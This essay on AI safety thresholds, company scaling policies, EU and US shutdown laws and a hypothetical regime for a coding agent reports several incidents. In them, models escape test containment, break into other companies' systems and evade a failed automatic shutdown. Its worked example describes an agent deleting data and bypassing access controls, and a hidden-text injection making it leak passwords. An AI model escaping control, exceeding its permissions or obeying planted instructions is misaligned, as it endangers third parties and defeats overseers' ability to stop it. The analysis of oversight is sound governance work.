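| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate itself no longer brings stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing. A written argument replaces tests chosen in advance. |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance. |
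| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops the unilateral commitment to pause. |

Anthropic said it set the self-replication threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that a model that reached the original threshold did not need the stricter safeguards. If a legislature had copied the 2023 threshold into a statute, a year later it would have been enforcing a threshold that Anthropic no longer believed in.

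The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic argued that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so theft by a few employees mattered less. That may be correct, but eight days after narrowing the requirement, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the ASL-3 standard. Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious of a change made just before the company had to meet the requirement.

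Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the more ambitious industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

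In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic promised a public risk report every three to six months on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. One fairly precise threshold remains, which classes a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic removes important information from the public version of a report covering such a model, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version and publish an assessment, which can criticise the company but can't stop the model.

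Anthropic changed the policy again soon afterwards. Anthropic lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026.

### Who decides, and what happens if a rival moves first

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model may go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

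Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes the first assessment and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* leave the decision to the company's internal governance bodies.

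All three companies have left themselves some room in case a competitor is less careful:

| Company | What a rival's behaviour changes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It promises to delay a highly capable model until it has strong safeguards, but only if it is clearly ahead or all its competitors have strong safeguards too. |
| OpenAI | It may relax a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. |
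| Google DeepMind | Its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |

Anthropic's two conditions for delaying leave a large gap. If Anthropic and a careless competitor are both about to finish a highly capable model, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. This is also when the public would most want somebody to slow down. However, Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to explicitly approve a decision to proceed when an argument about competitors' risks plays a major role in it.

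OpenAI's clause is narrower, but it ties the company's minimum safeguards to its rival's. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI blocked 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival blocked only 90 percent, OpenAI could in principle drop to 91 percent if it judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also need reliable information about the rival's safeguards. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own competitor clauses apply.

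### What set off OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The pause tested whether a company would stop valuable work on its own, though it did not take a product away from customers because the models had not yet been released.

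OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The framework defines that level in words, roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI did not name any score that had required it to stop.

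The company did publish one preset number. If its monitoring system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were "expected to pause the activity". The rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure.

Soon afterwards, on September 20, a research model working on a search task without internet access found a gap in the controls on the service that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. *What Would It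 Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, again in response to an incident rather than a score. Restarting also depended on judgement. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), the company said it would first confirm that it had closed the gap and have testers attack the system again, but it did not set a number of attacks the system had to survive. It also chose to abandon the model involved and start a new training run.

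OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output now also stops if the system itself breaks down. But a faster system would not have shortened most of the delay in September, which came from people not knowing whether to stop the run.

The November paper, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also covers that delay. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that monitoring now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. With detection after 15 minutes and a halt 35 seconds later, the September run would have ended less than 16 minutes after the escape began. This fixed trigger, with a threshold of one event, suits training runs because a false alarm wastes some computing time but doesn't interrupt service to customers.

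For larger decisions, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* relies on judgement. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI can halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The company also wants safety cases for training, similar to those California requires for driverless cars, but the paper calls these an "aspirational north star" and says OpenAI is still writing the framework for them.

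The company therefore decides both whether it has lost control and whether it has regained it. Zinner asks whether outsiders should examine the evidence before a restart. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, investigated the July break-in and published their own reports, but neither could have stopped the company from restarting the training.

### Does a threshold bind a company that can rewrite it?

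The February change convinced many critics that company thresholds are worth little. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now dismiss all such promises by AI developers. Thezvi says the claim that competitive pressure led Anthropic to weaken its commitments is oversimplified but not wrong, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

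The critics' argument is strongest when a company has a lot to lose by keeping its promise. A threshold matters only when the company would prefer to continue, which is also when it has the most reason to change the threshold. Even bank regulators, who didn't own the banks, found it hard to keep their promises to close failing ones.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company knew too little in 2023 to bind itself for years. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour behind OpenAI's August pause. The claim about safeguards looks weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed that its own models broke into other organisations'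 systems during tests.

Whether a company is justified in stopping alone depends on what it would achieve by continuing. As an invented example, suppose two careless developers each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careful one adds 0.5. If the careful developer stops, the total falls from 4.5 to 4 percent. If it continues, and its research and example reduce each rival's share to 1.7 points, the total falls to 3.9 percent, so continuing is slightly safer. If they reduce each share only to 1.9 points, the total is 4.3 percent and the careful developer should have stopped.

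Nobody can measure that influence well, and the developer, which has to estimate it, earns money by continuing. The argument about competitors is therefore reasonable in theory but a poor basis for letting a company waive its own threshold. An outside body would have less reason to overestimate the company's good influence.

OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that a company can stop alone and remain competitive. It stopped twice within three months, at a cost it described as great, and remained one of the leading developers. But one pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and OpenAI had its own reasons to regain control of agents that were breaking into other people's computers. A company might find it much harder to stop for a year over a danger that would mainly affect the public.

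State law makes changes to a company's thresholds more visible. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. The framework that the law covers may also differ from the company's better-known voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for legal duties, and Anthropic also addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. California's attorney general may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

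Both companies now say they want common rules. Anthropic wrote in February that third parties should probably judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. OpenAI has called for common limits, which would remove the excuse that a rival has moved first. But OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the safety check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

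### How a law can update its own number

Someone must also be able to change a public threshold, or it will go out of date as the compute figures have. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that the final draft of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, provided for no updates except for inflation.

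Arnold and Bernardo say legislators have three main worries about letting an agency change a number. Companies may be unable to plan, the agency may extend the law far beyond its purpose, and it may lack the expertise to choose well. Reviews on fixed dates help companies plan. A purpose clause can limit overreach, for example by allowing the agency to add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. To build expertise, the agency needs money, staff and access to companies' data.

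The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold as technology changes. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object to an amendment and can extend this to six. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can also revoke it earlier.

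California relies on fixed review dates. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and new ones every year after that, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure. Suppose a dangerous model below the threshold appears in February 2027. The department recommends a change in January 2028, the governor signs a bill that autumn, and it takes effect in January 2029, 23 months after the model appeared. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year (an invented rate), developers could by then build an equally capable model with about an eighth of the compute.

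The European method could be much faster, although the Commission still has to decide to use it. Speed matters more for a trigger that suspends models than for an entry threshold, because errors in a suspension trigger do more harm.

A law can also let a company ask for an exception without changing the number for everyone. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model from some duties if months of use have shown that it doesn't materially contribute to a particular risk. The company, an outside certifier or a regulator could make that finding. In the EU, a developer that wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk has to persuade the regulator, the European Commission. AI companies' own frameworks mostly leave the equivalent finding to the company.

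An expiry clause forces a decision by ending a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold has one. Such a clause prevents an obsolete number from surviving through neglect, as the limit on supercomputer exports did, but it also lets opponents defeat a useful rule by blocking a vote. Governments may also look for ways around the deadline. The main US export control statute expired in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. A legislature could avoid both problems by keeping the old number in force after the review date but requiring the agency to publish, within a month, either a new number or its reasons for keeping the old one.

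## Combining triggers and judgement in one regime

A law that keeps an old number in force until an agency replaces it, or explains why it hasn't, combines a fixed trigger with official judgement. Legislatures can also combine the two when they decide what happens after the number is crossed. They can do this in at least five ways, several of which can work together in one law.

### Five combinations

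Under a rebuttable presumption, crossing a numerical threshold leads to a legal conclusion unless the company disproves it. If a coding agent fails a safety test, for example, it is presumed unsafe until its developer shows that the result is misleading. This works best when the presumption is usually correct and the company holds the evidence about exceptions. It works badly when the company would have to prove something vague, such as that its model poses no danger to society, rather than something specific, such as that a test was wrongly scored.

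A legislature worried about forbearance can instead require officials to act unless they publish their reasons for not acting. American bank law comes close to this at the lowest capital tier, where a regulator that wants to avoid closing a bank must document why and get the FDIC's agreement. When such a requirement fails, it is usually because officials paste the same explanation into every exemption. Requiring a second agency to agree makes this harder.

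The number can also set a minimum penalty, which officials may exceed but not reduce. California's $3,000 penalty for serious water pollution works this way. A minimum is most useful for common violations where officials might favour local firms. But busy officials may charge the minimum every time, and large companies then treat it as the price of breaking the rule.

A fourth method is to pause the activity briefly and automatically while somebody decides what to do. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. This suits dangers that grow quickly, but it can go wrong if the trigger is too close to normal variation. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. The markets closed early twice in the first week, apparently in part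 because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator then dropped the rule.

Finally, the law can set out a ladder of rising consequences. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should usually start with persuasion, then move up to fines and finally the loss of a licence. The mild steps work because companies know that severe ones exist. A ladder suits recurring faults that a company can fix. It fails if officials never move beyond persuasion, or if the first violation is a disaster.

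### How the EU presumption works

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has the burden of proof, and if it fails to persuade the Commission, the model stays under the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. The act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

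The 10^25 figure is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that specializes in translation. It might submit test results showing that the model is far behind the most advanced ones in programming, biology and planning. A developer of a leading chatbot would have little to submit, because its test results would confirm the presumption. The right to rebut should become more useful as computing gets cheaper and more mediocre models exceed the threshold.

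The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. One criterion contains a second presumption, that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. An efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and sold to 12,000 European businesses could therefore be placed in the stricter class. Its developer could request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and would need new and objective reasons.

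The two routes correct opposite mistakes, but not equally well. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold has to make the case for exempting it, whereas the Commission has to notice a model below the threshold, gather evidence and reach a decision. An understaffed Commission will therefore tend to miss dangerous models that took little compute to train, and such models are becoming more common.

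The Commission has discretion over enforcement once a model is classified. It may demand documents, test the model, or ask the developer to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall it. Article 93 sets no maximum length for a restriction. The Commission may start with a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments the developer offers binding. The developer generally receives reasons and at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

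The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, although developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties.

The United States has no comparable statute in force, but its government can still use the export powers behind the Fable 5 order. The Institute for Law & AI describes those powers as "potentially legally questionable" and says they were never designed for frontier AI. It wants Congress to replace them as soon as possible, whether or not the order was wise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

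### The pending American proposals

Five proposals would give American officials a clearer power to stop a model. None was law in early December 2026.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on November 18 under which the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Developers would need verified plans for shutting down their models, so that an order could take effect quickly.

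The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. One sponsor describes a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues explain that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before company staff or outsiders used them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep to them.

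Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*.

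The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The maximum fines would be $2 million a day for lacking that ability and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

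| Proposal | What sets off a halt | Who decides | Closest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | An emergency | The state | State standards as a minimum, plus emergency judgement |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Serious and immediate danger, or unacceptable danger before release | Commerce Secretary | State and federal standards as minimums, plus emergency judgement |
| MONITOR Act | No approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Presumption against release |
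| FRONTIER Act, revised | A finding that a model is dangerous | Commerce Department | Judgement, informed by independent testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or another emergency | Homeland Security Secretary | Judgement, with a ladder from slowdown to shutdown |

No proposal in the table uses a measured score to stop a model automatically. The Kill Switch Act probably leaves the most to later rules. According to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), the act defines a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. That definition could include a coding agent deleting the wrong folder. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to decide which companies, models and incidents the act covers.

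Deciding which incidents trigger a rule may take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises a different proposed framework, cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents were serious enough to report. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of FRONTIER at least listed its "critical safety incidents", which include stolen model weights and loss of control, but it gave officials 180 days to write several of the other rules it needed.

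The sponsors have explained much less about how long a halt would last and who would review it. Under MONITOR, a model would presumably stay off the market until the regulator approved it. In their announcement, the SAFE sponsors promise "due process" without giving a time limit or naming a reviewer. Newsom's summary of his recommendations and Roll Call's account of the Kill Switch Act also omit both details. Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover these points for FRONTIER.

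Companies would still have some protection by default, because the Administrative Procedure Act usually lets them ask a federal court to review an agency's final order. Congress exempted export control decisions from that part of the act, so an order like the one against Fable 5 could be easier to challenge if it were issued under an ordinary AI statute. But a normal case can take months, and a company that loses its main product for that long may go out of business before the court rules.

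The Constitution might require a faster process. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state censor reviewing films before release had to go to court promptly and prove its case, and could hold a film back only for a short, fixed time. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech in the same way. If they decide that it does, MONITOR's approval requirement would be the most vulnerable of these proposals to a constitutional challenge.

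SAFE also has a timing problem. The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the Commerce Secretary could halt models that spring, but most of the standards that make such decisions predictable would not take effect until September 2028. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely almost entirely on judgement.

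Companies could also receive conflicting orders. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, so California could shut down a model that federal officials considered safe. This may catch dangers that federal officials ignore, but it also raises the chance that a harmless model is shut down. The proposals may never pass. Senator John Kennedy prepared a separate kill switch bill in September, when senators expected none of the pending AI bills to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

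### A power to block, with protection against misuse

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary use of that power. Anthropic's draft bill became public in October, and a spokesperson said it reflected proposals the company had made to lawmakers since June.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to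 the Commerce Department.

The figures make the power harder to abuse, because an official must at least claim a very large danger. But they don't work like a fixed trigger, because future damage can't be measured, and officials and the company would still argue over whether it was likely to reach a billion dollars. The threshold could also exclude serious harm, since the draft would give the government no power to stop a coding agent that was about to leak passwords from thousands of companies, with likely losses of $300 million.

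Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That could happen if courts read the word "only" as ruling out the broader export powers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome because it lost two models to those powers for 18 days, but that experience is also a fair reason to want limits on them.

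The draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Gujarat's experiment with pollution auditors suggests this rule is too weak, since a company can hire a more agreeable evaluator next time.

Another way to limit officials is to start with simple numerical rules. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the speed of AI development in *How to pace the US frontier*. They would begin with a temporary pause or simple quotas, such as requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers. Later, independent assessors would judge each company's overall risk, and the law might require each company to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1 percent per month. Lifland and colleagues prefer this later system if officials run it well, but they warn that it is more vulnerable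 to malice and incompetence in government.

Schuett and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite order, with broad principles first and more rules as knowledge improves. The disagreement depends largely on whether a government seems more likely to fail through ignorance or abuse of power. A government that knows little but acts in good faith can learn from judging cases, but one that might punish its critics should have less discretion, even if the early numbers are crude. The 1 percent monthly figure would allow a risk of about 11 percent over a year. It also wouldn't remove discretion, because two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a company's monthly risk was 0.5 percent or 2 percent.

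### A regime for one coding agent

A hypothetical company sells an agent that writes and repairs software for 20,000 businesses. The table sets out a regime for it, with invented figures that a regulator would need to adjust:

| Part | Provision |
|---|---|
| Measure | Serious violations in 1,000 separate runs on secret tasks. A violation means deleting data or getting around an access control without permission. |
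| Testing | Every three months and after each major update, by an auditor whom the regulator chooses and pays |
| Number | 20 violations |
| Automatic step | Within 24 hours, the agent needs a person's approval for every deletion and every change to access rights. |
| Decision deadline | Within 14 days an official lifts, keeps or tightens the restriction and publishes reasons. |
| Grounds for waiver | A scoring error that brings the count below 20, or evidence that the restriction would endanger people who depend on a named customer |
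| Limits on waivers | A second official must agree. A waiver for a named customer lasts 30 days. |
| Emergency power | An official can restrict or suspend the agent at any score if it poses a serious and immediate danger. Written findings follow within 72 hours, and the order ends after seven days unless independent experts confirm the danger. |
| Repeat failures | A second failure within a year stops sales to new customers. A third suspends the agent until it passes. |
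| Appeal | An independent tribunal hears the company within five working days. The restriction stays in force meanwhile. |
| Review date | The regulator reconsiders the test and the number every year. The old number applies until a new one replaces it. |

This regime uses all five combinations. A failed test brings an automatic restriction and creates a presumption that the company can rebut by showing a scoring error. An official must give reasons for lifting the restriction. The emergency power lets officials go beyond what the numerical trigger requires, and repeat failures bring increasingly severe consequences.

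With this number and length of test, as calculated earlier, an agent with a 3 percent violation rate passes about 2.2 percent of the time. An agent with a 1 percent rate has about a 1.4 percent chance of failing at least one of four tests in a year.

The regime also needs a rule for when an official misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a framework that would let developers release a model if the evaluator was late. But an order that continues until somebody acts gives officials no reason to hurry. In the model regime, if the official hasn't decided after 14 days, the approval requirement continues and the case goes straight to the tribunal. A full suspension under the emergency power ends by default, because it is much harder on customers.

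### Three cases

The company releases an update that makes the agent faster, and the next test finds 38 true violations. Starting the next day, a person must approve each deletion. An ambulance service that uses the agent for overnight repairs shows that waiting for approval could delay emergency calls, so two officials grant it a 30-day waiver and publish their reasons. The restriction still applies to the other customers.

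On day nine the official decides to keep the restriction until the company repairs the fault. The company finds that its training had rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, and it trains a new version. An auditor tests that version on new tasks and counts eight violations. An agent with a true violation rate of 3 percent would commit eight or fewer violations in only about two of every million such tests, so the official lifts the restriction. The failure stays on the company's record for a year.

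**A false alarm.** The initial count for a different version is 23 violations. The company sends the official the recordings and points out that nine of them came from one task, whose instructions allowed the agent to delete the files. A second auditor agrees, which lowers the count to 14, and the official lifts the restriction on day four.

If approvals took each customer ten minutes a day at $60 an hour, the false alarm cost customers all together $200,000 a day, or $800,000 over the four days. A suspension that cost each customer $500 a day would have cost $40 million in total.

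Bad luck is harder to identify than a scoring error. If one in ten agents is unsafe, an agent with exactly 20 correctly scored violations has about a 44 percent chance of being unsafe. The official should then order another 1,000 runs rather than lift the restriction because the company insists it was unlucky.

The agent passes its next test with six violations. A month later, a security researcher shows that hidden text in a public code library can make it send customers' passwords to a stranger. The test had never included such text, so the violation count did not reflect this risk.

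The official uses the emergency power that afternoon and bars the agent from sending data to unapproved addresses. Customers can still use it to write code. The official also has the demonstration repeated on three competing agents. Two of them fail in the same way, so the official gives their developers the same order. Written findings follow within 72 hours, and the independent experts confirm the danger on day six. The company repairs the fault by day 12. At the annual review, the regulator adds hidden instructions to the secret tasks, so the next agent with this weakness may fail them before it reaches customers.

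If the experts had found no real danger, the order would have ended after a week. This limits the damage an overcautious or hostile official can do, although a competitor could still win customers during that week.

### Is a combined regime too complicated?

A company mostly needs to know only three of the regime's eleven parts: what the test counts, what number it must stay below, and what happens if it doesn't. The other eight matter only to companies that fail the test or face an emergency order. Lawyers could still reasonably complain that eleven parts are too many.

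The combination can also save money compared with judging every case. Suppose that 100 agents take the test and ten of them are unsafe. About ten will fail. At the prices in the earlier cost comparison, each test costs $50,000 and each full decision costs $450,000. Judging all 100 agents would cost $45 million, and relying on the trigger alone would cost $5 million. Testing all of them and judging the ten that fail would cost $9.5 million. The extra $4.5 million is worth spending if officials prevent at least that much harm by correcting false alarms and choosing better repairs. (None of these figures includes the cost of writing the rules.)

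The complaint is stronger for a small regulator that doesn't yet have the staff, because it would struggle to find auditors, experts and a second official for every waiver. It could start with the test, the automatic restriction and a short emergency power, and send appeals to an existing court. The ladder and the detailed waivers could wait until it had handled some cases.

### Will the waivers swallow the rule?

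Even a few waivers can undo the benefit of a good test. In the example, 2.2 percent of unsafe agents avoid the restriction. If officials also waived it for one in ten of the unsafe agents that failed the test, about 12 percent would avoid it. If they waived it for half, 51 percent would. A regulator that grants waivers freely therefore wastes most of the money it spends on longer tests.

Waivers should be rare, because on the same figures fewer than one of the roughly ten agents that fail is likely to be safe. Scoring errors and customers such as the ambulance service will justify some more, but a regulator that waived the restriction in four cases out of ten would almost certainly be excusing unsafe agents. The law could require the regulator to publish its waiver rate and explain any year in which the rate exceeded, say, 20 percent.

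During the 2008 crisis, regulators closed about nine in ten critically undercapitalised banks within the 90-day deadline, which suggests that exceptions can stay narrow. But IndyMac's regulator needed no formal waiver because it changed how the bank counted its capital. A legislature should therefore restrict changes to how the number is calculated as carefully as it limits exceptions. The auditor could keep recordings of all 1,000 runs and publish any correction to the score, with the name of the person who asked for it.
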